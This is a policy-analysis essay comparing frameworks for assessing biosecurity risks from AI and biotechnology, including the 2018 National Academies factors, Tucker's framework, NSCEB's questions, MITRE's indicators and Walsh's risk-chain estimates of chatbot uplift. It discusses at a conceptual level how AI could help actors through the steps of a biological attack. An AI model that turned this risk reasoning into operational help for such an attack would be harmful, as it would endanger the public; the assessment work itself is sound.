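| Tucker | Ease of misuse | Low for beginners | Higher for beginners, though refusals get in the way |
| Tucker | Embodiment | Intangible | Intangible |
| Tucker | Convergence | Several technologies | Several technologies |
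| Tucker | International diffusion | Worldwide soon after release | The company can restrict service by country |

The 2018 framework makes clear that the design tool mainly benefits specialists and the chatbot benefits beginners. Its separate factor for the requirements of actors also lets an assessor record that neither product supplies materials or a laboratory. But the weapon factor adds little to the comparison because most of it concerns the protein, which is the same in both cases.

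Tucker's framework is better for assessing control. At the product level, the chatbot's developer can change the product for every user within hours. If the design tool's developer releases a safer version, people can keep using the old one. A government would therefore have to manage the design tool's risks at other levels, for example by setting rules for the institutions that supply DNA.

Embodiment, however, is misleading. Both products get the same tangibility rating because they are software, but the important difference is who holds the copies. Treating software as one intangible category may have been reasonable in 2012, but an assessor of AI models needs to distinguish between a file that people can copy and a service that they can only use.

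The chatbot also complicates the committee's point about contact with researchers. Someone who can ask a chatbot may not need to approach a colleague, who might have become suspicious. But the company that runs the chatbot may notice a worrying pattern of questions, which nobody can do when a program runs on a private computer. An assessor could record both effects under the 2018 framework, but none of the framework's questions would prompt anyone to consider them.

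Both frameworks leave out several facts about the AI itself, such as how reliably the chatbot refuses harmful requests and how often it gives wrong advice, which could ruin a beginner's project or lead to an accident. An assessor could put the results of model evaluations under "ease of use", but would find no guidance on how a good or bad result should change the rating. The 2018 report mentions machine learning mostly as part of laboratory automation and health-data analysis. The National Academies reviewed five converging technologies, including nanotechnology and 3D printing, but did not list AI separately.

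A chatbot that operates the design tool for its user is the hardest case to rate, because the combination partly removes the weaknesses in both columns of the table. In the 2018 framework, this belongs under synergy. The committee judged that one combination of capabilities warranted a high level of concern, but it merged synergy with ease of use and the other elements into one usability rating, so a reader cannot tell how much of the rating comes from the combination. In Tucker's framework, the convergence count goes up and governability presumably goes down, but the risk of misuse changes only if the assessor decides to treat the pair as a new technology.

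Neither framework has a rule for when to do that, so two teams could each follow their instructions and still leave the pair unrated.

### What the Geneva trial showed

In 2019 international experts had a chance to try both frameworks side by side. In a working paper for a Biological Weapons Convention meeting that summer, the United States argued that assessment tools help governments focus attention and resources on the most likely or most concerning threats. Member states had discussed risk assessment for years without agreeing on a method.

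On 1 August, during a break in the treaty's meetings in Geneva, the National Academies ran a workshop with the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. Almost 30 people from 17 countries and 3 international organisations took part. According to Bowman and colleagues, the participants' expertise ranged from the life sciences and chemistry to public health and security policy. They worked in groups of about 12 to 15, and each group could apply both frameworks to two hypothetical cases.

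In one case, vaccine research on an animal virus unexpectedly produced a strain that could spread among people, and some of the experimental information reached other scientists before anyone discovered the problem. In the other, researchers engineered a common gut microbe to treat a serious hospital infection and built in a switch to stop it from surviving elsewhere. The groups were more concerned about the virus and saw less near-term reason for concern about the gut microbe, whichever framework they used.

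This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. Leaving ties aside, two cases can be ranked in only two ways, so if two groups had tossed a coin for each framework, all four rankings would have matched one time in eight. The cases were also not close in risk, and even without a framework, many experts would probably have worried more about the virus. Every group used the frameworks, so there was no unaided group for comparison.

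The two sets of results were not independent either. The same people applied both frameworks, so they could remember their first conclusions. The frameworks are also related, since the 2018 committee drew on Tucker's. To make them comparable, the organisers used only the technology-assessment part of Tucker's framework, which resembles the 2018 one. Nobody tested the decision tree, so the trial provides no evidence on whether different experts would choose the same policies.

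A stronger test would assign each framework to a separate panel and use more cases, including some that are hard to tell apart. Ten cases would provide 45 pairs to compare instead of one. The organisers could then check whether the panels agreed on each factor as well as on the overall order. Two panels can agree that a case is worrying but recommend different safeguards, because one is concerned that the technology is easy to use and the other that the harm would be hard to contain.

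The trial provided more evidence about how the framework works in discussion. English was a second language for many participants, and some found they were interpreting parts of a framework differently. The shared factors helped them find and clear up these differences, but they were all talking in one room. The trial therefore does not show that two ministries filling in the framework separately would get the same result, and a treaty with more than 180 members would need separate assessors' results to be comparable.

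*Assessing the Potential Biosecurity Risks and Benefits of Advances in Science* (InterAcademy Partnership, 2019) describes the work as a pilot exercise, and Bowman and colleagues called for further trials with other users and other kinds of cases. Neither of the Geneva cases was about AI.

### The 2018 framework six years later

In 2024, DiEuliis and colleagues applied the 2018 framework to newer biotechnology. Two of the three authors, Diane DiEuliis and Michael Imperiale, had served on the original committee, which Imperiale chaired. They knew the framework well, but their article is closer to a review by its designers than to an independent test.

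The framework worked best on the microbiome, where it allowed the usability of the technology to be reconsidered without also raising the rating for its usability as a weapon. An assessor of AI could treat a new model the same way, raising the rating for ease of use but leaving the rating for production unchanged until there is evidence about laboratory work.

They next assessed materials that combine living and non-living parts, such as the self-repairing concrete that researchers are developing with microbes. They judged the risk of malicious use to be low, because the work was at an early stage and required a lot of expertise and infrastructure. The main worry they could identify, and the only one they considered realistic, was the theft of trade secrets, which does not fit any of the four factors. An assessor who filled in only those factors would have reported a low risk without mentioning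 theft.

Bioelectronics, which joins living tissue to electronic devices, was harder to rate. The authors found the field too broad for a simple assessment, since it includes both medical sensors and small soft robots that move when light makes their muscle cells contract. They thought some of this work might carry unanticipated risks, though none like conventional biosecurity risks. Here too, an assessor would do better to split the field before rating it, as the 2018 committee did with its widest bar.

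The article also has a section on AI, in which DiEuliis and colleagues review earlier work on AI and biosecurity and criticise its methods, rather than rating AI factor by factor. They point out that these assessments do not always involve experts in AI algorithms or biological data, who would know what a model can and cannot do and how good its training data are. The results of an AI analysis are also often hard to confirm by independent methods.

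The article itself shows why that expertise matters when it describes AlphaFold, a biological AI tool, as a large language model. Assessors who confuse the two kinds of systems may expect a structure predictor to help beginners the way a chatbot does, and so give it the wrong ratings for ease of use and expertise.

The 2018 committee had 13 members, with expertise including microbiology, computational tools, bioinformatics and risk assessment. A committee for AI and biotechnology would also need people who build and test AI models. Adding them would be easier than redesigning the framework and would probably improve the ratings more than adding another set of questions.

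### How the frameworks meet the criteria

Measured against the fourteen criteria, the two frameworks have somewhat complementary strengths.

| Criterion | 2018 framework | Tucker's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Democratisation | Covered by ease of use and access to resources | Covered by accessibility |
| Needed skill | Covered by access to expertise | Covered by ease of misuse |
| Vulnerability | Partly covered, under mitigation | No separate measure |
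| Governability | Partly covered, under prevention | Five measures and five levels |
| Magnitude of consequences | Harm to people only | Covered |
| Existing countermeasures | Covered, but rated only for illustration | Partly covered, through the policy options |
| Accidents and misuse | Misuse only | Mainly misuse |
| Interaction | One element, with no guiding questions | A count of technologies |
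| Stated baseline | Missing | No separate measure |
| Revision | A list of developments to monitor | Continued monitoring |
| Stated uncertainty | Width of the bar | No separate measure |
| Benefits | Excluded | Considered when choosing policies |
| Link to decisions | None | Decision tree |
| Comparable results | Limited evidence from Geneva | Limited evidence, for one part only |

The framework's weakness on accidents is easy to overlook because one of the Geneva cases began with an accident. The groups could discuss it, but the framework's factors concern what a hostile person could do with the result. They do not cover how often researchers make such mistakes or whether the laboratory would contain the strain. An assessor could add these questions, but a busy one working from the official list probably would not. Including benefits is also complicated. Some participants in Geneva wanted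 to use the same factors for risks and benefits, since ease of use helps legitimate researchers too, while others wanted measures of public health or economic development.

Any assessor of AI could borrow the 2018 framework's way of showing when a rating needs revision. For each capability except the lowest-ranked one, the National Academies listed the main bottlenecks and the developments that might remove them, and marked the developments that commercial demand was likely to advance. For the notional design tool, an assessor might list beginners' inability to interpret its output as a bottleneck, and a chatbot that can interpret it for them as the development to watch. When such a chatbot appears, assessors will know which part of the rating to reconsider. Someone must still be responsible for checking the list, and neither framework assigns that responsibility.

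The 2018 framework does not link its findings to decisions, and this was partly deliberate. The committee had not considered intelligence about who might want to cause harm, and it said that its report was not a threat assessment. It expected others to combine its findings with such information. This is a reasonable division of labour inside a defence department, which has analysts with access to secret information. A university or an AI company that used the framework would have a ranking of concerns but no obvious next step. Tucker's decision tree provides one, although a company would have to replace most of the options for states with measures it can take itself, such as restricting access.

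Some of the gaps would be quite easy to fill. An assessor could add a baseline question to the 2018 framework, write questions for synergy, and rate likely combinations of tools as separate items. In Tucker's framework, the embodiment factor could include who holds the copies, and the convergence factor could cover what a combination makes possible instead of how many parts it has.

The slowness of careful assessment is harder to fix. The 2018 committee first met in January 2017 and published its final report the following year. A company could assess each new model more quickly with a smaller panel, but that panel would lack some of the range of expertise that made the committee's judgements credible.

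## Frameworks built for AI and biotechnology together

An assessor has to extend the factors from Tucker and the National Academies committee to cover a chatbot, because neither was writing about chatbots. Three other frameworks were designed for AI and biotechnology together. O'Brien and Nelson published a hybrid framework in 2020. Early in 2024, the staff of a US commission proposed three questions for policymakers, and the research organisation MITRE published a framework for people who watch for emerging threats.

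### O'Brien and Nelson's hybrid

O'Brien and Nelson wrote for health security specialists, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. They expected many benefits from combining AI and biotechnology, including precision medicine, better disease surveillance and a quicker response to public health emergencies. They developed the hybrid framework after comparing three published frameworks, which they applied to examples from both fields to identify the strengths and limits of each.

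Syafitri and Mantoro say an assessor might want a hybrid because the National Academies' four factors cover only risks from synthetic biology. In the hybrid they describe, the assessor rates a technology on the six criteria, from democratisation to existing countermeasures, and uses specific scenarios to make the ratings more precise.

Assessors need a scenario to apply some of the criteria sensibly. For example, how much skill someone needs to design an enzyme with AI depends on the person, the program and the laboratory. An assessor can judge this for a second-year student using a free program under supervision in a teaching laboratory.

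The assessor ends up with six judgements for each scenario. Syafitri and Mantoro mention no weights or rule for combining them, so someone still has to decide whether poor governability matters more than a high skill requirement. The result also depends on the choice of scenarios. A panel that writes scenarios only about hostile experts will learn nothing about the risk from careless beginners.

A health agency or a university committee could use the hybrid without secret information, provided it had people who understood both fields. The hybrid also remains more useful than its date suggests, because none of its six criteria refers to a particular kind of AI model. The criteria still apply after the arrival of chatbots, although the answers have changed.

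### The Commission's three questions

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) advises the US Congress. NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a short paper by its staff, is for policymakers who are considering regulation or other oversight. It does not necessarily represent the commissioners' official position. The staff suggest assessing risk by three factors:

- **Tool.** Is it a large language model or a biological AI tool?
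- **Skill.** How experienced is the user with biological experiments, on a range from amateur to expert?
- **Intent.** Does the user mean well or not?

They combined the first two factors in a table, which they adapted from an explainer by CSET. Its entries on risk, in shortened form, were these:

| User | Language model | Biological AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | May wrongly believe they have all the knowledge they need | None of concern, because the tool is probably too hard to use |
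| Expert | None of concern | More harmful designs, designs that escape screening and, less probably, harmful properties nobody intended |

The staff were judging the models of January 2024. They held that language models did not then significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, because the models offered only what was already on the internet and could not replace hands-on training. A minister's adviser could go through the questions in a few minutes. The answers give a short description of the concerns, without a grade, which may be enough to show the adviser that one rule will not suit both a chatbot and a specialist's design program.

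Intent is harder to use than the other two factors, and the table leaves it out. For experts with a language model, the staff list help with brainstorming new pathogens or toxins as an advantage and, in the same box, record no risk of current concern. Such help benefits the user, but whether it benefits anyone else depends on what the user wants. If the table had separate rows for good and bad intentions, this entry would probably have been listed as a risk.

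The NSCEB staff acknowledge that intent is difficult to determine. A company sees only what people type, and before a launch it has no users to observe. The staff also note that a model trained on incomplete or biased data could lead a well-meaning user to make something more harmful by accident. An assessor of a new product therefore has to answer the question twice, once for users who intend harm and once for those who don't.

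The answer can also vary by country. In *A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence*, Ramakrishnan (2024) names scientific training and intent as the two main factors that turn a digital design into something physical, which matches the Commission's second and third questions. Despite its title, this brief for Indian policymakers recommends policies and has no rating structure, but its discussion of intent is useful. Ramakrishnan argues that the groups that pose the greatest threat in India want broad political support or international recognition, so they are unlikely to choose a weapon that breaks a strong taboo. An assessor elsewhere might have to consider groups without that reason for restraint, even if the tools and the users' skills were the same.

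All three questions concern the AI tool and its user, but CSET warns that a focus on AI alone may distract from existing gaps in biosecurity that more comprehensive oversight could close. A supplier that sells to anyone without checks is a problem whether or not the customer has used a chatbot, and none of the three questions covers it.

### MITRE's framework for watching threats

LaLonde, Tobias and two colleagues at MITRE wrote *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (2024) for a different reader, the US government. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, sponsored the work. The researchers wanted to provide an initial framework for evaluating the risks, along with indicators for the government's horizon scanning, the routine search for early signs of change.

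Their analysis is broader than the Commission's. It covers four types of tool: chatbots, and specialised tools for proteins, for enzymes and metabolic pathways, and for the evolution of viruses. It separates biological threats into traditional, enhanced and novel agents. It also considers a range of actors, from a "dabbler" to national governments, in seven illustrative stories, four of which are about governments.

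These distinctions matter because the same tool can help some actors much more than others. Traditional agents require the least expertise, but governments are also best prepared for them. Novel agents require the most expertise and resources, so few organisations could attempt one even with AI. LaLonde and colleagues concluded that chatbots were easy to use but in some circumstances no more helpful to research than a web search, while specialised tools were harder to use but had more effect. They thought it highly unlikely that AI would give an unskilled person dramatic new capabilities.

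An indicator is an observable sign that a threat may be developing. The MITRE researchers identify several chokepoints for anyone who wants to use advanced tools: access to the models, training data and computing power, and the technical knowledge to use them. They consider the point where knowledge from a computer enters a laboratory a key area to monitor, and cite orders for suspect DNA as an example. An analyst could turn each chokepoint into a question with a checkable answer, such as whether a program that used to need a computing cluster now runs on a laptop, or whether someone has built an interface for people who cannot code.

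An assessor can use indicators like these to decide when to look again, but can easily misread them as evidence of a plot. Suppose 10 out of every million DNA orders come from someone with bad intentions, and an indicator flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million orders, it will flag about 10 dangerous ones and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. An analyst with other information about the customers can narrow down the flagged orders. A DNA supplier or an AI company usually has much less of this information, which is one reason the framework suits governments best.

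LaLonde and colleagues advised repeating the analysis at least once a year. On that schedule, their February 2024 findings were due for a second review by early 2026, so an assessor should not cite the comparison with web searches as a description of current models.

The MITRE researchers also wrote that existing AI risk frameworks did not specifically examine the use of AI tools in biotechnology, although O'Brien and Nelson had published their hybrid almost four years earlier. They may not have counted it as an AI framework, or may not have known of it. Syafitri and Mantoro knew of it but chose a scoring method from intelligence analysis for their own assessment. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the hybrid has had less influence than one would expect given its subject.

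### One product, two sets of answers

A hypothetical company plans to launch a chat assistant for small food businesses. The customer describes the enzyme they want, and the assistant runs a protein-design program. If the customer approves the design, the assistant sends it to a contract laboratory, which makes and tests the enzyme. The assessor imagines a brewer with no training in biology whose real aim is to clear cloudy beer.

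The Commission's first question is hard to answer because the assistant is both a language model and a biological AI tool. An assessor who treats it as a language model would worry that the brewer will be overconfident. One who treats it as a biological AI tool would have no concern, on the premise that amateurs cannot use such tools, even though the company built this one so that they could. A third assessor might count the brewer as an expert because the assistant supplies the missing expertise, which would place the case in the box with the most serious risks in the table. The brewer's good intentions rule out deliberate misuse but not an accident.

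The hybrid gives a steadier answer, on a plain reading of its six criteria:

- **Democratisation** is high, because any food business can open an account.
- **Needed skill** is low for the design and the laboratory work, but the brewer cannot tell whether the result is safe to drink.
- **Vulnerability** lies mostly at the laboratory, which may check orders from software less carefully than orders from scientists it knows.
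- **Governability** is good, since the company runs the assistant on its own servers and can switch it off.
- **Magnitude of consequences** is modest in this scenario: a spoiled batch, or some drinkers with an allergic reaction.
- **Existing countermeasures** are the assistant's refusals and the laboratory's checks, and the assessor should find out whether they work.

One could reasonably conclude that the company can launch if the laboratory checks every order and a qualified person tests the enzyme for safety. The Commission's questions could not have led to this conclusion because they do not cover the laboratory.

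The two designs also react differently when the case changes.

| Change | Commission's questions | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile biochemist replaces the brewer | Concern rises sharply, on both skill and intent | The consequences could be much worse, but only if someone writes this scenario |
| The company lets people download the whole system | No change | Governability falls sharply |
| The laboratory stops checking orders | No change | Vulnerability rises and a countermeasure disappears |

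The first row shows a weakness of the hybrid. Its six criteria do not include intent, so a panel that thought only of the company's intended customers could complete the assessment without considering an attacker. The Commission's third question would have prevented that. Adding this question to the hybrid would take little work. For every scenario with an honest user, the panel would write one with a hostile user and rate both.

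### Whether to sort risks by type of tool

The problem with the brewer's assistant will become more common. The CNTR Monitor, a German publication on technology and arms control, sorts the AI tools of concern into language models, biological design tools and AI-enabled automation. It describes these categories as useful for assessing specific risks but says the lines between them are increasingly blurred. A tool can fall into one category, any two or all three, which gives seven possible combinations. A table with one column per category covers only the three in which a tool belongs to a single category.

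The NSCEB staff advised policymakers to consider safeguards for future systems in which a chatbot helps people program a design tool. They called the risky version of this scenario "still far from a reality", but also reported that one company had already announced a chatbot that controlled a suite of design tools and was available only to its own employees.

This is most serious for the Commission's table, where amateurs with biological AI tools are not a concern only because the tools are hard to use. A good chatbot interface removes that reason. In MITRE's framework, the tool is one of several inputs, so a wrong label may still leave the analysis of the actor and the agent intact. The hybrid does not depend on tool types, but its users have to remember to write scenarios in which tools work together.

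One alternative is to sort systems by what they can do. *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics*, published in January 2026, proposes five levels of capability, which rise with the potential for misuse. The lowest covers basic predictions from protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences much as chatbots are trained on text, and its base risk is low to moderate. With levels like these, an assessor would not need a new category each time a developer connected two products. The assessor would still have to consider access and control, because a powerful tool has the same capability whether it is limited to ten vetted users or installed on a million laptops.

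The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends treating AI models, design tools and autonomous laboratories as one interacting system. It calls for federal rules on advanced models and autonomous laboratories that exceed set limits "independently or when combined". Covering combinations matters because two products can each stay below a limit that they exceed together.

There is still a case for keeping the types, because they help an assessor decide whom to ask and what to test. Testing a chatbot's refusals and testing a protein program's accuracy require different experiments and often involve different companies. A combination also does not always work as well as its best part. Ramakrishnan notes that language models produce made-up facts and that a non-expert cannot tell when this has happened. If the brewer's assistant misunderstands the request, the design program may produce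 an excellent enzyme for the wrong purpose, and nobody will notice before the laboratory has made it. The types are useful for describing the parts of a system, but the rating should depend on what a particular user can achieve with the whole, which the assessor has to test or at least argue for.

### The demand for numbers and a life cycle

In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) also criticise O'Brien and Nelson's 2020 paper because it calls for more robust frameworks but does not supply "a quantifiable or lifecycle-mapped structure". A life-cycle structure would set out what assessors should examine at each stage of a system's life, from the choice of training data through release to later updates.

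CORTEX, the alternative from Muhammad and colleagues, scores the ways AI systems fail in areas such as healthcare and finance. They sorted more than 1,200 recorded incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. Each group's score starts from its likelihood and impact, and the assessor adjusts it for factors such as the setting, the applicable governance rules and the risk that remains after safeguards. A computer simulation then shows how much the score could vary. They argue that without such figures, overseers cannot tell whether a chatbot's invented facts are more dangerous than a recommendation system that slowly becomes less accurate.

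They have a point about comparison, because if one product is worse on governability and another requires less skill, the hybrid does not show which is riskier. A government with money to examine only one of them would have to rely on the panel's overall judgement, and another panel might choose differently.

The numbers would be hard to obtain. CORTEX draws on a large collection of real failures, but for AI in biology, the NSCEB staff found few empirical studies that measured the risk of a specific model leading to a harmful agent. Researchers had used biological AI tools to generate potentially risky sequences on a computer, but had not yet shown whether these sequences could produce anything harmful.

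Simulation does not make up for missing data. Suppose experts can say only that a hypothetical project has between a 1% and a 50% chance of success, and the analyst treats every value in that range as equally likely. After 10,000 simulated draws, the average will be 25.5%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. That margin covers only the error from averaging a limited number of draws. A reader who sees "25.5% ± 0.3" will probably take it for a measurement, although the true chance could still be anywhere from 1% to 50%.

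Overstating the danger can also do harm. According to Ramakrishnan, US intelligence found that American officials had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons by insisting that people could make them cheaply and easily. An alarming risk score based on little evidence might have the same effect.

The complaint about the life cycle still seems right. Governability, for example, falls on the day a company publishes a model's files, so a single rating would be wrong either before or after that day. Users of the hybrid could fix this without any numbers by rating each scenario at several stages, such as before training, before release, and whenever someone connects the model to new equipment.

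A later proposal, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026), shows that the two demands can be separated. It describes an early risk–benefit review for biological AI models. Developers would need a review if their model could reasonably be expected to have a capability of concern, or if it would be trained on certain sensitive kinds of biological data. The second condition applies before training begins, when the plan is still easy to change. Like the hybrid, the proposal has no numerical scoring.

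### How the designs meet the criteria

DiEuliis and colleagues found that frameworks for AI and biology differ widely in which risks and consequences they cover and in how well they balance risks against benefits. These three differ in the same ways. In the table, the entries for the hybrid refer to its six criteria and its use of scenarios.

| Criterion | Hybrid | Commission's questions | MITRE's framework |
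|---|---|---|---|
| Democratisation | Covered | Partly, through the user's skill | Covered |
| Needed skill | Covered | Covered | Covered, with attention to tacit knowledge |
| Vulnerability | Covered | Missing | Partly, at the step from computer to laboratory |
| Governability | Covered | Missing | Discussed through policy and safeguards |
| Magnitude of consequences | Covered | Risks named but not graded | Partly, through the type of agent |
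| Existing countermeasures | Covered | Mentioned, not rated | Discussed |
| Accidents and misuse | Depends on the scenarios | Both | Mainly misuse |
| Interaction | Depends on the scenarios | Noted as a future problem | Tools considered mostly by type |
| Stated baseline | No separate criterion | The internet, for language models | Web searches, for chatbots |
| Revision | No separate criterion | No review date | Yearly or more often, with indicators |
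| Stated uncertainty | No separate criterion | Gaps in evidence described | Limitations described |
| Benefits | No separate criterion | Listed for each kind of user | Acknowledged |
| Link to decisions | No separate criterion | Advice on safeguards, no rule | Supports horizon scanning |
| Comparable results | Shared headings, no numerical scale | Easy to apply, but intent and mixed tools invite disagreement | Shared categories of tool and agent |

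The Commission's questions are brief, but they cover honest mistakes as well as misuse, and the table lists what each kind of user gains, which the hybrid's criteria leave out. The questions cover almost nothing outside the conversation between a person and a model.

The entries on baselines need more care now than in 2024. Both the Commission's staff and the MITRE researchers compared chatbots with what people could find online, which was sensible when chatbots were new. People now have last year's models as well, so an assessor has to decide whether to include those in the baseline. Suppose beginners complete 20% of a set of harmless planning tasks with a search engine, and each of five successive models adds five percentage points. Each model looks like a small step when compared with its predecessor, but beginners using the fifth complete 45% of the tasks, more than double what they managed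 with the search engine. A developer deciding whether to release one more model may care most about the five-point gain, but a government that wants to know how the danger has changed since 2024 needs to know the total gain of 25 points.

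## Estimating probability and consequence step by step

A 25-point gain on planning tasks does not tell a government how much more danger it faces, because someone with a better plan can still fail at everything that comes after it. A risk chain is a model that splits a harmful scenario into steps, each with its own probability of success, so an analyst can see how much a gain at one step matters to the whole. For a scenario with n steps,

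P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Risk = P × C

where pₖ is the chance of success at step k once all the earlier steps have succeeded, P is the chance that the whole plan succeeds, and C is the consequence, usually in deaths. The second line is the shortcut that Kaplan and Garrick distrusted, and it causes the trouble they expected when the worst outcomes are rare.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

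Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of steps to examine whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the small number with a lot. Their model has two main assumptions. The first is that actors' power follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in power makes actors rarer by a constant factor. The second is that the chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for the weakest actors, rising steeply in the middle and levelling off for the strongest.

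Under the model, if an event occurs, a strong actor is the likely culprit, even though weak actors are far more numerous. Shortening the chain can quickly reverse this result. The illustrative figures below compare 1,000 weak actors, who each have a 20% chance of success at every step, with one strong actor, who has a 90% chance.

| Steps | Expected successes, 1,000 weak actors | Expected successes, one strong actor |
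|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.53 |

With five steps, the strong actor's expected successes are nearly double those of all the weak actors combined, but with three steps, the weak actors' combined total is about eleven times the strong actor's. AI could shift the balance toward weak actors by taking over a step or by improving their odds at each one. If their chance of success rose from 20% to 30% at all five steps, their expected successes would rise to 2.4, about four times the strong actor's.

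When steps differ in difficulty, Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step is the main limit on the overall chance of success. If four steps each have a 90% chance of success and a fifth has a 1% chance, the overall chance is 0.66%. Help that made all four easy steps certain would raise the total only to 1%, while doubling the chance of success at the hard step would raise it to 1.3%. An assessor who tests a chatbot on the easy steps may therefore record large gains that hardly change the risk.

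In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that for the most catastrophic scenarios, one late step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than those before it, and that AI doesn't make that step easier. If so, only well-resourced actors would matter. Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says attribute the risk to the many weak actors. In their abstract, however, they consider a powerful actor the more likely culprit unless the chain of steps is short. Montague's argument is theoretical, and his estimate of the difficulty is a guess that spans a factor of a thousand. But he raises the right question, which is whether any step is so hard that help with the others is nearly irrelevant.

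The 2020 model also has a narrower use than its title suggests. It estimates who would probably be responsible for an incident, so a government still needs another method to estimate how often incidents will occur.

### Walsh's paired scenarios

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) uses a chain of steps to isolate AI's contribution to risk. It pairs each scenario without AI with an otherwise identical one in which the actor also uses AI. AI raises the risk if it increases the probability or the consequence without reducing the other by more.

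Walsh gave both twins the same five steps, from the first idea to the final act, because AI tools at the time could not reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. That assumption is now dated. If an automated laboratory takes over a step, the analyst has to compare chains of different lengths, and Sandberg and Nelson's result changes fastest when the lengths differ.

He also held the consequence fixed at a hypothetical 100,000 deaths, although probability and consequence affect each other. A choice that would make the outcome worse can make the plan harder to carry out, and a more severe outbreak can bring a stronger public health response.

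To estimate the probabilities, Walsh used data from an OpenAI trial in which experts scored people's written answers to five planning tasks for accuracy, from 0 to 10. Half the participants had a chatbot and the internet, and half had only the internet. Walsh used the spread of scores on each task as the spread of possible probabilities for one step. In each of 10,000 runs, a Monte Carlo simulation drew a random value for every step and multiplied the five together.

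| | Internet only | Internet and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall probability | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Notional consequence (deaths) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per scenario | 500 | 1,700 |

Both expected death tolls are probabilities multiplied by the same notional consequence of 100,000 deaths (0.005 × 100,000 = 500 and 0.017 × 100,000 = 1,700). With a notional consequence of 1,000 deaths, the results would have been 5 and 17. The ratio is 3.4 whatever consequence the analyst picks, because it comes entirely from the scores.

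The 500 expected deaths are an average, not a forecast. In this calculation, 995 out of 1,000 attempts without AI kill nobody and the other five kill 100,000 people each. The figures are per scenario, not per year, and Walsh does not estimate how often anyone would try. He calls both scenarios theoretical and says the number of assumptions may limit the framework's use for quantitative assessment, though he still expects it to be a valuable basis for discussion.

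### What the accuracy scores measure

The weak point of Walsh's estimate is that it uses accuracy scores as probabilities. Walsh acknowledges that developing a plan is different from executing it, and he labels the simulated quantity the probability of successfully developing a plan. But multiplying this probability by 100,000 deaths assumes that everyone who writes a good plan carries it out.

A score of 10 meant that an answer included all the key steps of the task, so the scores are not really probabilities of writing a good plan either. If ten students write instructions for growing a yeast culture and all leave out half the key steps, they might all score 5, and probably none of them will grow any yeast. If five score 10 and the other five score 0, the average is still 5, but half of them may succeed.

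Multiplication also magnifies noise. Walsh reports that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, so at least some of the gap may be due to chance. If the true baseline is between 0.30 and 0.40 at every step, the product lies between 0.0024 and 0.010, a fourfold range that is wider than the 3.4-fold difference attributed to the chatbot. All five errors would have to go in the same direction to reach those extremes, but smaller errors multiply too. The 10,000 runs don't reduce this uncertainty, because they reuse the answers of the same 100 people.

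None of this shows that the true ratio is below 3.4. The ratio could be close to 1 if the main obstacle is laboratory work that a chatbot can't help with, but it could be above 3.4 if a chatbot is most useful when someone is stuck halfway through an experiment, because a written test would miss that benefit.

Walsh's qualitative alternative avoids some of these problems. The assessor grades the chance of success at each step as low, medium or high, then looks for steps where AI would change the grade. In his hypothetical example of an unskilled actor, the first step is already easy, so he suggests that AI's effect on some later steps may deserve more attention. He stresses that the grades are his judgement alone. He also suggests using the National Academies' 2018 factors to check how existing AI tools affect each capability, though that would again give only a relative ranking.

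### When the steps depend on each other

Walsh's simulation multiplies the probabilities of success at each step as if the steps were independent, so success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Hypothetical numbers, not taken from Walsh's data, can illustrate the effect of this assumption. In this example, every step has a 0.35 chance of success without AI and a 0.44 chance with it.

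| | Without AI | With AI | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent steps | 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.005 | 0.44⁵ ≈ 0.016 | About threefold |
| Success at the first step guarantees the rest | 0.35 | 0.44 | About a quarter |

The same improvement can triple the risk or raise it by a quarter, depending on how strongly the steps depend on one another, which nobody has measured. The fully dependent chain in the second row has the smaller relative increase but adds more expected deaths, because its baseline risk is much higher. With 100,000 deaths at stake, it adds 9,000 expected deaths, compared with about 1,100 for the independent chain. Analysts therefore need to report both the ratio and the difference.

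Real cases lie between the two rows. One person usually attempts all the steps, and someone who is good at one is often good at the others. If half of a group have a 60% chance at every step and half have a 10% chance, the average chance per step is still 35%, but the group's overall success rate is about 3.9%. That is more than seven times the result of the independent calculation, and nearly all the successes come from the stronger half. Dependence between steps can also lower the overall rate, for example when someone spends so much money on an early step that they cannot afford a later one.

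AI is a new source of dependence between steps because one chatbot may advise on all of them. A model that is good at biology raises the odds of success at every step, and if the company suspends the user's account, the user loses that help at every step.

Part of the problem is easy to fix when the same people have attempted every step. The simulation can pick a person at random and use all five of that person's scores, instead of drawing each score separately. This preserves any dependence between the scores in the data, though it can't correct for what the scores fail to measure.

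### An adversary who chooses

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had built a much larger model in 2006. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk to guide biodefence spending. Experts supplied the probabilities for an event tree, a branching version of the chain that ran from a terrorist group's decision to attack through to the consequences.

DHS asked the National Research Council to review the method. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), the review committee advised against basing any decision on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee mainly objected that DHS had modelled terrorists' decisions as random events. Event trees come from the study of reactor accidents, storms and similar hazards, which, unlike terrorists, do not look for weaknesses to exploit. The committee held that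 the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

The difference can reverse a decision. For example, a building has two doors, and an intruder who tries either one gets through 20% of the time. The owner can afford either one very good lock, which would cut the chance to 2% at door A, or two fairly good locks, which would cut it to 12% at each door.

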